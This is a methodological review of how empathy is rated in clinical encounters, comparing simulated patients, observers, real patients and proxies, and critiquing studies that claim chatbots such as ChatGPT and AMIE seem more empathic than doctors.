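Hepner and colleagues had both the simulated patients (SPs) and an observer use the same two instruments, an overall score from 1 to 10 and the JSPPPE. This lets us compare the effect of changing the instrument with the effect of changing the rater. The 56 volunteers, all fourth-year or sixth-year students, each spent 18 minutes with an SP playing a woman with dizziness, a headache, or pain in the chest or abdomen. The cases were designed to involve similar levels of worry. The table gives the rank correlations.

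| | SP, overall | SP, JSPPPE | Observer, overall | Observer, JSPPPE | Coded verbal empathy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student, overall | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| SP, overall | | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| SP, JSPPPE | | | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Observer, overall | | | | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Observer, JSPPPE | | | | | 0.41 |

Scores correlated 0.88 or 0.89 when the same person used both instruments, but when two people used the same instrument, the correlation was 0.44 for the overall score and 0.63 for the JSPPPE. In this study, who did the rating mattered much more than which instrument they used, so choosing the rater may deserve more care than choosing between two questionnaires.

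The near-perfect agreement between instruments won't hold for every pair. In the first Brazilian study, the same patients filled in CARE and the JSPPPE, and their scores correlated at only 0.56. CARE also covers explanations and plans, so patients had more reason to answer the two differently.

The last column of the Geneva table is only weak evidence for preferring the observer's rating. The observer's overall score correlated more strongly with the coding than the SPs' did, but with only 56 encounters, the confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 0.35 to 0.72 for the observer and 0.01 to 0.50 for the SPs. On the JSPPPE, the two correlations are nearly the same, at 0.41 and 0.34.

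The only observer was an experienced communication teacher who had written the four cases, watched the encounters live, and later coded the students' words and gestures with a colleague, so her overall ratings were not independent of the coding. The two coders' high agreement (kappas of 0.80 to 0.87) supports the coding but doesn't solve this problem, because if she had a particular idea of what empathy sounds like, it would have influenced both her ratings and her coding.

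The SPs were also at a disadvantage because five of them shared the 56 students, so any differences in how strictly they rated added noise to their scores, while the observer applied one standard throughout. Hepner and colleagues conclude that overall scores from SPs and observers are both valid measures of students' empathic behaviour. That conclusion is generous for the SPs' overall score, since a correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7 percent of shared variance.

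### When simulated patients are more generous

A study at the University of Florida, *Are evaluations in simulated medical encounters reliable among rater types?*, compared the two kinds of rater on a longer form. At one OSCE station, 93 interns explained discharge instructions to a Spanish-speaking patient through a telephone interpreter. The SPs completed a 30-item form immediately afterwards, and two researchers trained in healthcare communication later completed the same form from video.

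In the results table, the SPs gave the higher score on 21 of the 22 items with a significant difference, and observers did so only for eye contact. The abstract gives these numbers as 20 of 21, but the table's individual entries support the higher numbers.

One of the 21 items was whether the intern "expressed understanding of the patient's emotions". On average, SPs gave credit for this 80 percent of the time and observers 67 percent. The two largest gaps, however, were on matters of fact. SPs credited 67 percent of interns with telling the patient to keep using her nicotine patch, and observers credited 16 percent. For telling her not to start smoking again, the figures were 72 and 24 percent. The gap on the emotion item therefore may not mean that SPs felt something that didn't show on camera.

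Whether an intern mentioned the patch is a matter of fact, and the observers could replay the video to check. The simulated patients probably gave credit for a lot of advice that the interns never gave, whether from faulty memory or goodwill. The same habit, rather than any special insight into how the conversation felt, could explain their higher empathy scores.

The design can't separate these explanations, because the SPs rated live encounters from memory and the observers rated recordings. The researchers acknowledge this and cite earlier work in which people rating from video gave lower scores than people rating straight after the encounter. A fairer test would have some SPs rate their own recordings, or have observers sit in the room and fill in the form from memory.

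Other studies found much closer agreement. In *Agreement between simulated patients and faculty* (Yousuf and Yousuf, 2019), three people rated each of 32 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology at six stations in Karachi: an SP, a specialist in the field and a faculty member from outside it. Scores from any two of the three correlated at 0.84 or 0.85, and the ICCs were all above 0.9.

Yet the SPs' scores averaged 65.2, the outside faculty's 53.7 and the specialists' 49.2. Gaps this large would lower an ICC for absolute agreement, so the published ICCs almost certainly measure consistency. They also look like ICCs for the average of two raters. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if two raters' scores correlate at 0.84, their average has a reliability of 0.91, which is about what the paper reports. The SPs in Karachi ranked the trainees much as the specialists did, but with a pass mark of 55, the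 results would have been very different depending on who did the rating. Yousuf and Yousuf advise caution about using SPs as raters in high-stakes examinations.

Training may explain some of the difference between studies. The Karachi SPs had more than six years' experience of OSCEs and three hours of preparation, in which they rated a practice encounter and discussed their scores. Yousuf and Yousuf contrast this with an earlier study of radiology residents, where the scores of SPs with less training correlated only 0.3 to 0.5 with those of faculty. At Hull York, the SPs were also very experienced, and their average scores were almost identical to the examiners'. SPs are therefore not necessarily lenient, but a school or chatbot developer should check how their scores compare with other raters' before combining them.

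Even moderate disagreement matters when a score leads to a yes-or-no verdict. In *Can we rely on simulated patients' satisfaction with their consultation*, simulated patients played a woman who had noticed blood when using the toilet and feared cancer. They then said whether they were satisfied, and professional observers judged from video whether the young doctor's communication was acceptable. The two verdicts differed in 26 percent of the 62 consultations.

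### Real patients and trained raters

Simulated patients have nothing at stake, so their ratings are an imperfect guide to those of real patients. *Rating Communication in GP Consultations* (Burt, Abel and colleagues, 2016) compared ratings by real patients in England with ratings by four doctors experienced in teaching communication. Straight after a video-recorded consultation, patients answered seven questions from a national survey, including how good the GP was at "treating you with care and concern". The four doctors later rated 56 of the recordings on a scale derived from the Calgary-Cambridge guide. The scale measures communication in general, not just empathy.

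Nationally, 94 percent of patients rate their GP as good or very good on every one of these questions. To get enough variety in the scores, Burt and colleagues recruited from practices with low scores and chose half of the 56 consultations because the patient had been critical. The most common patient score was still 100 out of 100, while the trained raters' median was 4.3 out of 10.

Patients' scores correlated 0.29 with the raters' average, or 0.33 after a correction for the raters' unreliability. Patients gave scores of at least 75 to 15 of the 18 consultations that the raters placed in the top third, and to 8 of the 19 in the bottom third. A low score from a patient was therefore a fairly good sign of a problem, but a high score didn't rule one out.

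Averaging ratings from many patients might reduce the error. Burt and colleagues simulated 100 doctors and found that the average of 30 patient ratings correlated 0.97 with the doctor's skill. However, they built the simulation so that better doctors got higher scores on average and all other variation was random, which averaging cancels out. If one doctor's patients are all generous for the same reason, such as loyalty to a village practice, more ratings won't remove the error.

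Burt and colleagues think the most likely reason for the lopsidedness is that some patients notice poor communication but are reluctant to give a doctor a low rating. A national survey in Israel supports this. *The importance of combining open-ended and closed-ended questions* reports that hospital patients often gave high satisfaction scores while describing a bad experience in their own words. They did this much more for doctors and nurses than for ward conditions, which suggests they were sparing people's feelings.

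Patients may have less reason to rate a chatbot generously than a doctor, since it has no feelings to hurt and they don't need its goodwill at their next appointment. If patients inflate their ratings of doctors out of gratitude but feel no such pressure with a chatbot, comparing the two sets of ratings would be biased against the chatbot. The size of this effect is unknown, partly because patients might also be grateful to the clinic that provides the chatbot. Asking for a written comment alongside the score, as the Israeli survey did, is a simple way to look for the effect.

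### Why the gap may be different in text

Burt and colleagues use a model of what each rating is based on to explain the disagreement. A patient's rating draws on her past experience of the doctor and the practice, her expectations and the outcome of the visit. An observer sees only the recording and judges it against professional norms. Patients and observers may be measuring related but different things, in which case neither is wrong.

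In the Brazilian data, patients at the private clinic gave an average CARE score of 43.5, compared with 38.2 at the public one, and returning patients gave 43.4, compared with 42.3 for new ones. The doctors may have behaved differently, but patients' opinions of the waiting room or memories of an earlier visit could produce the same pattern, and an observer with a recording wouldn't know about either.

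People also seem to rate a consultation more generously when they took part in it. In *Training doctors briefly and in situ to involve their patients*, which is about shared decisions rather than empathy, independent observers gave doctors an average of 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 4 for involving the patient. The doctors' questionnaires about the same consultations averaged 2.7 and the patients' 3.3.

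Non-verbal behaviour adds to the gap when people meet face to face. In Geneva, students' non-verbal scores were strongly related to the observer's overall rating but correlated only 0.39 to 0.40 with the SPs' ratings. For eye contact alone, the correlation with the SPs' ratings was −0.05. An SP has to remember her lines, respond to unexpected questions and judge the student at the same time. The Florida researchers cite evidence that SPs miss a significant amount of non-verbal behaviour when they have to improvise.

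Some of these causes are absent from text chats, so the size of the gap in medicine is a poor guide to its size in chats.

| Cause of disagreement | In a consultation | In a text chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | The patient relies on it, while an observer can replay the video | Both can reread the messages |
| Non-verbal cues | Both have them, but an observer can attend to them more closely | Neither has any |
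| Personal history and fears | Only the patient knows them fully | Unchanged |
| Professional training | The observer has a standard to compare with | Unchanged |
| Gratitude and dependence | They push patients' scores up | Probably weaker towards a chatbot |

If the woman and the nurse still disagree about a chatbot's reply when both have it in front of them, we can rule out forgetting. They more likely disagree about what she needed, which makes the disagreement worth investigating. For example, the nurse may have wanted the chatbot to ask an open question about the woman's mother, when the woman wanted to know whether the scan would hurt.

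### Whose ratings predict how patients fare

If raters measure different things, one way to choose between them is to see whose scores predict outcomes that matter. Psychotherapy has the most evidence. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), in *Empathy*, combined 59 samples with 3,599 clients and found an overall correlation of 0.31 between therapist empathy and outcome, which is about 9 percent of the variance. They also separated the results by who had judged the empathy:

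| Measure of empathy | Average correlation with outcome | Number of results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Client's rating | 0.32 | 38 |
| Observer's rating | 0.25 | 27 |
| Therapist's self-rating | 0.20 | 11 |
| Empathic accuracy | 0.08 | 5 |

Empathic accuracy is how well a therapist can predict what clients will say about themselves, such as which symptoms they would report. It was the only measure in the table without a significant link to outcome. The client's rating had the strongest link, but it was not significantly stronger than the observer's or the therapist's, so the table is weak support for the common claim that only the client's view counts. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) updates the analysis with 82 samples and 6,138 clients. It reports an overall correlation of 0.28 between empathy and outcome, and all three kinds of rating again predicted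 outcome better than accuracy did.

The therapists' 0.20 is surprising after the results from Brazil. Therapists usually see a client for many sessions and can notice when they have misunderstood, so their self-ratings may be better informed than a doctor's. In medicine, the evidence on self-rated empathy conflicts. *Training residents in patient-centred communication and empathy* (Noordman, Post and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which doctors with higher self-rated empathy had diabetic patients with better blood sugar control. The second Brazilian paper cites a more recent study that found no such link.

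In the Dutch cancer study, patients who rated their oncologist's empathy ten points higher reported, on average, about three points less distress on a 50-point scale and half a point more satisfaction out of 10. They were also less anxious afterwards. The oncologists' ratings of their own empathy were not related to any of these outcomes.

However, this comparison favours the patients because they supplied both the empathy rating and the outcome. Someone in a good mood when the questionnaire arrives may report a kind doctor and little distress, even if neither caused the other. Ratings by oncologists and observers don't have this advantage, so the observers' 0.25 in psychotherapy is more impressive than it looks next to the clients' 0.32.

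The CARE results show signs of the same problem. In the Scottish survey by Sweeney and colleagues, patients who gave high CARE scores had four to six times the odds of improved symptoms, and similarly raised odds of feeling able to cope. Their odds of being satisfied were 20 times as high for telephone consultations and 36 times as high for those in person. The link is strongest for satisfaction, the outcome most similar to the empathy rating itself. Patients answered up to 30 days after the consultation, so some may have remembered their doctor as kinder because they had recovered.

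Evidence linking the JSPPPE to patients' behaviour is weaker than it appears. Hojat and colleagues report an association with compliance, but they compared scores from patients whose doctor had recommended a screening test with scores from patients whose doctor hadn't. Among patients over 50, those whose doctor had recommended a colonoscopy gave an average score of 30.8, and the others gave 24.7. Of those who received the advice, 81 percent followed it, but the study doesn't show that patients with more empathic doctors were more likely to do so. The difference in scores shows either that patients think better of doctors who recommend screening or that such doctors are also more attentive in other ways.

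The number of empathic remarks is the worst predictor of outcomes. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) covers 43 samples with 2,710 clients. The number of reflections, in which a therapist puts the client's feelings or meaning into words, had a correlation of about 0.02 with how well therapy went. In one transcript, a coder would count the therapist's guess at the reason for a client's feelings of failure as a reflection, even though the client sighs, is silent for almost nine seconds and says no.

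The result suggests that scoring chatbots by counting phrases such as "that must be exhausting" could be misleading. A language model can easily put one in every reply, whether or not it fits. VR-CoDES is less vulnerable to this problem because coders tie each response to something the patient expressed, but they still record the type of response, not its quality.

### Matching the rater to the claim

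Researchers who collect ratings from several groups can end up reporting whichever gives the best result. Noordman and colleagues gave Dutch residents a three-day course in communication and empathy and filmed consultations before and after. Patients' CARE scores rose significantly, from 39.5 to 42.7. An observer's ratings of the residents' empathy rose from 3.75 to 3.95 out of 6, which was not significant. Whether the course appears to have worked therefore depends on whose ratings are used.

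The two results are broadly compatible. Both scores rose, and agreement between observers was so poor (an average kappa of 0.26) that the study could easily have missed a real improvement. The patients' result is also tentative, because the study had only nine residents and no control group. In the study of shared decisions, by contrast, patients reported no improvement after training, while the doctors' ratings rose. Researchers should name the main rater before collecting any scores, because choosing afterwards gives them several chances of finding a success.

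The choice of rater should depend on the claim being made. The psychotherapy literature distinguishes between the empathy a therapist feels, the empathy they express and the empathy a client receives, and each is best judged by a different rater.

| Who rates | What the score can support | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The clinician who wrote the reply | The writer meant to be empathic | Says little about what patients perceive |
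| The patient who received it | This patient felt understood | High scores can hide poor communication |
| A simulated patient | A trained stand-in felt understood in a scripted case | Often lenient, and the fear is acted |
| A trained observer | The reply meets professional standards of empathic communication | Can't show that it reached the patient |
| A coder | The reply responded to particular hints of distress | Doesn't capture how well it responded |
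| A proxy rater | People like these raters find the reply empathic when they imagine being the patient | Has neither the patient's stake nor the observer's training |

Patients' own ratings are the most direct evidence of whether they feel understood, and nobody else's can fully replace them. A clinic that also wants to catch bad replies should have trained observers read a sample of the chats, including some that patients rated highly, because many patients in Burt's study were content with consultations that experts thought poor.

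A proxy rater is someone asked to judge a reply as if they were the patient who received it. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the people who filled in CARE after watching a film of a GP were proxies. Studies of AI often use them. They are easy to recruit, and any number of them can read the same reply. But a healthy volunteer who imagines finding a lump isn't losing sleep over it or waiting for a scan. She doesn't know what the real patient left out of the message, and she may judge how the reply reads more than how it would feel to receive it.

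Reporting such scores as patients' ratings would be a mistake, but they could still be a good substitute. The clinic can test this by asking patients to rate the replies they received and, with consent, asking proxies to rate the same exchanges. If the average ratings from ten proxies put the replies in nearly the same order as the patients' ratings, the clinic can use proxies for routine checks. The test should include enough frightened patients to examine separately, since a calm volunteer is most likely to misjudge them.

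## How studies comparing AI with clinicians have scored empathy

The claim that chatbots are more empathic than doctors goes back largely to one study. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues took 195 questions that physicians had answered on Reddit and put them to ChatGPT-3.5. Clinicians who didn't know the source of each reply then scored it from 1 (not empathetic) to 5 (very empathetic) for "the empathy or bedside manner provided". They rated 45.1 percent of the chatbot's replies as empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent of the physicians'. They preferred the chatbot's reply overall in 78.6 percent of the 585 evaluations.

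The questions came from real people and the raters were blinded, but the measure of empathy was weak. The item combined empathy with bedside manner, though a doctor can have a pleasant bedside manner without understanding much. None of the raters had asked the questions, and the physicians were volunteers answering strangers anonymously. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) reused some of these replies in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* and warn that the replies probably don't show how physicians write to their own patients.

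### What the reviews pooled

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies up to November 2024 that compared the empathy of chatbots and clinicians. In 13, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the clinicians. The two exceptions were both in dermatology. Of the 15 studies, 13 had data that the reviewers could pool, all on ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4. The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations in the chatbots' favour (confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). According to the review, this gives a ChatGPT reply a 73 percent chance of seeming more empathic than a clinician's.

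The results behind that average range from −0.99 for ChatGPT-3.5 against dermatologists to 2.08 for ChatGPT-4 against staff who handle patients' complaints. The nine ChatGPT-4 studies averaged 1.03, and the true differences varied across studies with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so the true difference in a new, similar study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 2.1. The four ChatGPT-3.5 studies averaged 0.51, with a confidence interval that included zero.

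Some of the spread in results probably comes from differences in what the researchers asked. One item was "How empathetic or friendly is the response?" Another was about compassion, and a third used a scale from a detached tone to a strong connection. In one study, clinicians first decided whether they could use a draft and could then select empathy as a reason. Converting every result to standard deviations puts them on one scale, even though friendliness and understanding are different things.

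Fourteen of the 15 studies used no validated instrument, and only three reported any test of reliability. Clinicians, students, lay people or patients rated the replies in place of the people who had asked the questions. The choice of rater could change the result. In a lupus study, rheumatologists scored ChatGPT-4's replies significantly higher than their colleagues' only in Chinese, while patients did so only in English.

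Only one study, by Maida and colleagues (2024), used a validated instrument, the CARE questionnaire. Patient proxies scored replies from ChatGPT-3.5 and from neurologists to four common patient emails. The chatbot scored 1.38 points higher on a scale from 10 to 50 (confidence interval 0.65 to 2.11). This difference, 0.15 standard deviations, was the smallest among the pooled results that favoured a chatbot.

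One study can't show that the chatbots' advantage nearly disappears when empathy is measured with a proper instrument. The neurologists may have written better replies than the volunteers on Reddit, and the published evidence for CARE doesn't cover proxies who read single emails. The confidence interval is narrow because the study had many ratings, but they all concerned the same four emails.

A second review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, appeared in July 2026. Richter, Buszello and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2025, only about four months after Howcroft's search ended, and found ten studies. They pooled four of them and got a difference of 1.02 standard deviations (0.44 to 1.60). This does not independently support the figure of 0.87, because both reviews include the results from Ayers and Maida. Richter and colleagues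 also used no formal tool to assess the risk of bias.

Their abstract gives the Ayers result as an odds ratio of about 9.8, but that is the ratio of the two percentages (45.1 ÷ 4.6). The odds ratio is about 17. Neither number measures how much more empathic the replies seemed, because both depend only on how many replies passed a cut-off. A reply just above the cut-off counts the same as one that scored the maximum of 5.

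### A newer model and different doctors

The intensive-care study by Kokita and colleagues used GPT-5.0, which is newer than ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 but, like them, no longer current. The 30 healthcare professionals gave ChatGPT's answers and the doctors' answers the same median empathy score, 3.2 out of 5. The 15 lay raters gave ChatGPT a median of 3.3 and the doctors 3.0, a difference that was not significant in the main analysis. A second analysis, of individual ratings, found a small advantage for ChatGPT among the lay raters (0.22 points).

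Answers that doctors revised from ChatGPT drafts scored much higher, with medians of 4.3 and 4.1. However, the study had no answers that one doctor drafted and another revised, so the improvement could come from having a second writer rather than from the AI.

We can't conclude that GPT-5.0 is less empathic than its predecessors, because the doctors it was compared with were different too. They were intensive-care specialists with more than ten years' experience who had been told to give clear and empathetic explanations. The doctors in *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (2024), by He, Zhang and colleagues, fell somewhere in between, answering questions about autism on a paid Chinese consultation site. Clinicians rated the responses in all three studies in the table.

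| Source of the clinicians' replies | Clinicians' replies rated empathetic | AI replies rated empathetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteers on Reddit (Ayers) | 4.6% | 45.1% (ChatGPT-3.5) |
| Doctors on a paid site (He, Zhang and colleagues) | 43.5% | 62.3% (ChatGPT-4) |
| Specialists asked to be empathetic (Kokita and colleagues) | 43.0% | 42.1% (GPT-5.0) |

The highest figure for clinicians is more than nine times the lowest, compared with about one and a half times for AI. The studies also differed in language, questions and wording of the scale, so the table can't show what caused this difference. It suggests, though, that the gap reported in 2023 had at least as much to do with the doctors' circumstances as with the chatbot's abilities.

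### Whether longer replies explain the difference

A chatbot can easily write four paragraphs where a doctor with five minutes would write a short reply. If raters favor longer replies, some of the chatbots' advantage in empathy scores may be due to length rather than empathy.

The most direct evidence in Howcroft's review comes from a 2024 study by Soroudi and colleagues. Medical students rated answers that plastic surgeons, other providers and ChatGPT gave to questions about breast reconstruction. ChatGPT answered in both a full and a brief format. Its answers as a whole scored significantly higher than the providers' (P < 0.001), but the brief ones alone did not (P = 0.125).

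The brief replies may still have been more empathic than the clinicians'. They scored higher on average, and the study was too imprecise to rule out a large difference. The estimated difference for ChatGPT-4 was 0.83 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 1.75. Comparing the full and brief formats with each other is a better test of whether length affects scores, and the full format scored higher for GPT-3. Howcroft and colleagues list the Ayers study as a second case in which longer chatbot replies earned higher ratings.

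In the intensive-care study, by contrast, length was not associated with the ratings, and adjusting for it hardly changed the comparison. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the doctors', with a median of 234 Japanese characters against 336, but scored about the same. Length may therefore matter only in some settings, perhaps because a four-line reply looks curt on a forum but normal elsewhere. Adjusting for length can also remove a real difference in empathy if the extra words address a second worry.

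### Who wrote the reply and who readers think wrote it

Patients should usually know whether a reply came from a chatbot, but blinded raters don't. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall therefore varied the actual author and the stated author separately. They drew 65 questions at random from the Ayers set. Each participant read one question, imagined being the patient, and read one reply from either ChatGPT or a physician. The instructions randomly attributed the reply to a chatbot or a physician, regardless of who wrote it.

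The researchers recruited 2,484 people online and kept the 1,454 who passed an attention check, remembered the stated author and could summarise the question. These participants rated empathy and four other qualities from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | ChatGPT reply, "chatbot" label | ChatGPT reply, "physician" label | Physician reply, "chatbot" label | Physician reply, "physician" label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
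| Empathy | 3.30 | 3.65 | 2.33 | 2.58 |
| Quality | 3.94 | 4.19 | 3.10 | 3.22 |
| Trust | 3.58 | 3.94 | 2.76 | 3.12 |
| Liking | 3.45 | 3.86 | 2.60 | 2.79 |
| Goodness | 3.66 | 4.05 | 2.78 | 2.95 |

With the same label, ChatGPT's replies scored about one point higher for empathy. The "physician" label added about 0.3 points, regardless of who wrote the reply. Readers therefore saw the most empathy in ChatGPT replies that they attributed to a physician.

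When the replies were labeled correctly, ChatGPT still scored higher, but its advantage in empathy fell from about 1.0 to 0.72 (3.30 against 2.58), and its advantage in trust fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Ruben and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar result among people who received the replies themselves. These people felt more heard by a chatbot than by a person when they didn't know who had written the reply, but less so once they learned it was a chatbot. A clinic that tells patients about its chatbot, as it should, can't expect the full advantage found in blinded studies.

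The published effect size for actual authorship on empathy is a partial eta squared of 0.60, which means that authorship explains 60 percent of the variance left after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. But the degrees of freedom (1 and 59) imply that the analysis used about 60 averages, not 1,454 individual ratings. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between readers, so authorship probably explains a good deal less of the variance in individual ratings.

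The groups were also uneven, since 978 of the remaining participants had seen the "physician" label and only 476 the "chatbot" label. If more people failed the checks after seeing the "chatbot" label, the two groups may no longer be comparable. That would weaken the evidence about labels more than the evidence about authorship.

ChatGPT's replies scored between 0.8 and 1.0 points higher on all five ratings, as we would expect from a halo effect or from replies that really were better in every way. The effect of labelling a reply as a physician's is more revealing, because the text stays the same. The label raised all five ratings, by between about 0.2 points for quality and 0.36 for trust. Some of this increase may be reasonable, since a physician is accountable for advice in a way that a chatbot isn't. But a label can't make a reply better written, so readers' beliefs about the author evidently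 influenced more than one judgement. The ratings support the claim that readers preferred ChatGPT's replies, but not that those replies stood out for empathy in particular.

To find out what the readers might have been responding to, the researchers had 11 trained students code the replies without telling them that AI was involved. Five or six students scored each reply from 1 to 3 on 13 features, and their agreement was excellent.

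| Feature | ChatGPT | Physicians | Difference in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seems hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalised, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Structured response | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Validates feelings or expresses concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
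| Reassures | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |

ChatGPT validated feelings more often than clinicians, but the larger differences were in signs of attention and effort. This fits the idea that readers were comparing unhurried replies with hurried ones. ChatGPT's replies were also less directive but contained the same amount of medical jargon.

The researchers then grouped the features into broader components to predict the empathy ratings. These components explained 62 percent of the variance in ratings for physicians' replies but only 22 percent for ChatGPT's.

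Ruben and colleagues excluded replies that asked the patient for more information, because the conversation would have continued. The original set had only 12 such replies, but asking about a patient's feelings is one of the three parts of empathy in the EPITOME coding scheme. Scoring single replies gives no credit to a doctor who asks for more information before answering.

### When raters agree on an unvalidated item

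Custom items can produce reliable scores. In the autism study, three chief physicians from different hospitals rated replies to 239 questions from 100 patients, and their intraclass correlation for empathy was 0.863. The type of intraclass correlation isn't stated. If it describes the average of the three raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.68 for one rater, more than twice the 0.28 in the intensive-care study.

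The three physicians may have agreed about which replies were polite and thorough, rather than which were empathetic. The study's definition covers respect, effective communication, compassion, emotional connection and meeting the patient's physical, psychological, social and spiritual needs, and its scale runs from "lacking" to "very humane". Physicians could rate a polite, thorough reply as humane on that scale. To show that the score measures empathy, the researchers would need other evidence, such as whether autistic patients and their families felt understood when they read the replies that scored well.

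Individual raters in the intensive-care study agreed poorly, with a single-rater ICC of 0.28, but the average of 30 healthcare professionals' ratings has a reliability of about 0.92. The averages therefore dependably show how such raters ranked these answers.

The autism study also contains some evidence against a strong halo effect. ChatGPT-4 scored higher than the physicians for empathy (3.64 against 3.13), but the physicians scored higher for relevance and usefulness. The raters preferred a physician's reply in 46.9 percent of evaluations and ChatGPT's in 34.9 percent. The rest went to ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot that scored about the same as the physicians for empathy. The raters evidently didn't give every high score to the reply they liked best, and more empathy was not enough to make them prefer a reply.

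### From single replies to live conversations

In *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* (Nyman, Noromies and colleagues, 2025), 75 students each had a 10 to 15 minute video interview about their wellbeing, then rated the interviewer's empathy using CARE. One group spoke to an interviewer who could freely paraphrase what they said, a second to the same interviewer limited to six set responses, and a third, without knowing it, to recordings of her. The average CARE scores were 38.9, 38.5 and 31.5, respectively.

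A person listened to the interviews, held in 2017 and 2018, and chose which clip to play, so the study is not evidence about AI despite the word "automated" in its title. It is useful because the second and third groups had the same questions, the same six responses and the same rules for choosing among them. Their transcripts would have looked much alike, but their scores differed by seven points. Something in the live delivery, perhaps timing or facial expression, made the difference, and raters who read only the text would have missed it.

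Even in a live conversation, not every CARE item applied. Participants answered "not applicable" 128 times, and 99 of those answers were for the items on taking control and making a plan, where they made up two thirds of all answers. The researchers replaced the "not applicable" answers with statistical estimates and advise caution about those two items.

Google has tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), its experimental medical AI system, in several trials modelled on the OSCE. The latest, reported in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), compared a version built on Gemini 3 models with ten primary care physicians. Fifteen patient actors worked through 100 scenarios with the physicians by video and with AMIE by both video and text. The actors rated each consultation on items adapted from the General Medical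 Council's patient questionnaire, a clinical examination called PACES and a guide to patient-centred communication. Twenty other physicians judged the recordings, using PACES and the communication guide.

For empathy in the video consultations, the physicians who judged the recordings gave AMIE 82 percent of the possible score and the human doctors 71 percent, a significant difference. The actors' empathy ratings did not differ significantly between the two, and their ratings for rapport and partnership were higher for the doctors, but not significantly. The trial therefore supports the claim that AMIE is more empathic than doctors only when the ratings come from observers rather than the people in the conversation. Google's announcement, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026), reports that the actors rated AMIE favourably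 on empathy and rapport compared with the doctors. Readers could easily take that for an advantage that the article's results don't show.

The trial has two important advantages over the text studies. AMIE's consultations averaged 8.9 minutes and the doctors' 9.3, so longer consultations don't explain AMIE's higher ratings. The actors also distinguished between explanation and empathy, preferring AMIE's explanations but not finding it significantly more empathic.

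The doctors had to keep their cameras off to match AMIE, which had no face. This may have hidden a good part of the empathy they normally convey, since in the Geneva study the observer's empathy rating correlated more strongly with non-verbal behaviour than with coded verbal empathy. AMIE scored only 29 percent in separate automated tests of how well it handled patients' emotional state and mood. A system can apparently score well on empathy while missing much of what patients show, perhaps because the scenarios seldom depended on it.

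*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), by Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, reports on 98 patients in Boston who chatted by text with an earlier version of AMIE before an urgent care appointment. The patients and a panel of three physicians rated the chats on four of the same PACES items, including empathy. Most ratings were favourable, but the physicians' ratings were higher than the patients' on all four items.

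This reverses the pattern in Geneva, where simulated patients gave medical students higher scores than the observer did. It fits the idea that patients are less generous to a chatbot than to a person, though the physicians may also have been comparing AMIE with the rushed conversations they see at work. The patients also gave lower ratings than actors did in previous AMIE studies, which is a reason for caution about the actors' scores in the video trial.

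The Boston study can't show whether AMIE is more empathic than a doctor, because the patients didn't rate their doctors on the same items. A physician also watched every chat and spoke to the patient before the survey, so some of the goodwill in the patients' answers may have been for the physician. The study excluded people who sought help for their mental health, for whom empathy may matter most. Palepu and Schaekermann mention an ongoing nationwide randomised study of AI in virtual care, which could provide a comparison with real patients if it measures empathy for both the AI and the clinicians.

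### How the designs measure up

All but one of the 15 studies in Howcroft's review blinded the raters, and many used questions from real patients. He, Zhang and colleagues also removed phrases that would have identified the chatbots. Blinding still needs a check, because style can reveal a machine. Brodeur and colleagues asked physicians to guess whether diagnoses and treatment plans came from AMIE or a doctor. The physicians guessed in 84 percent of cases and were right in 59 percent of all cases, or about 70 percent of their guesses. The blinding therefore worked only partly, even though the researchers had put both sets of plans in the same format.

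The grades below are judgements of how well each study's design meets the standards in the earlier sections. A "good" design largely meets them, a "fair" one partly meets them, and a "weak" one mostly doesn't.

| Design | Instrument | Rater | Agreement | Halo | Sample | Done well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forum replies scored by clinicians (Ayers) | Weak: one item with two ideas | Fair: clinicians, no patients | Weak: no reliability test, according to Howcroft | Weak: same raters also scored quality | Fair: 195 real questions, but volunteer doctors | Blinded raters |
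| Replies from a paid site scored by specialists (He, Zhang and colleagues) | Weak: custom item | Fair: specialists, no patients | Fair: ICC of 0.863, type not stated | Fair: empathy and usefulness favoured different authors | Fair: 239 real questions from one site | Removed signs of AI authorship |
| Forum replies scored by online proxies (Ruben and colleagues) | Weak: single items | Fair: proxies imagining the patient | Fair: excellent among coders, but each reader saw only one reply | Weak: five ratings moved together | Fair: 65 questions from the same forum | Separated the author from the label |
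| Emails scored with CARE (Maida) | Fair: validated, but not for this use | Fair: patient proxies | Weak: no reliability test, according to Howcroft | Weak: one person answered all ten items | Weak: four emails | Used an established questionnaire |
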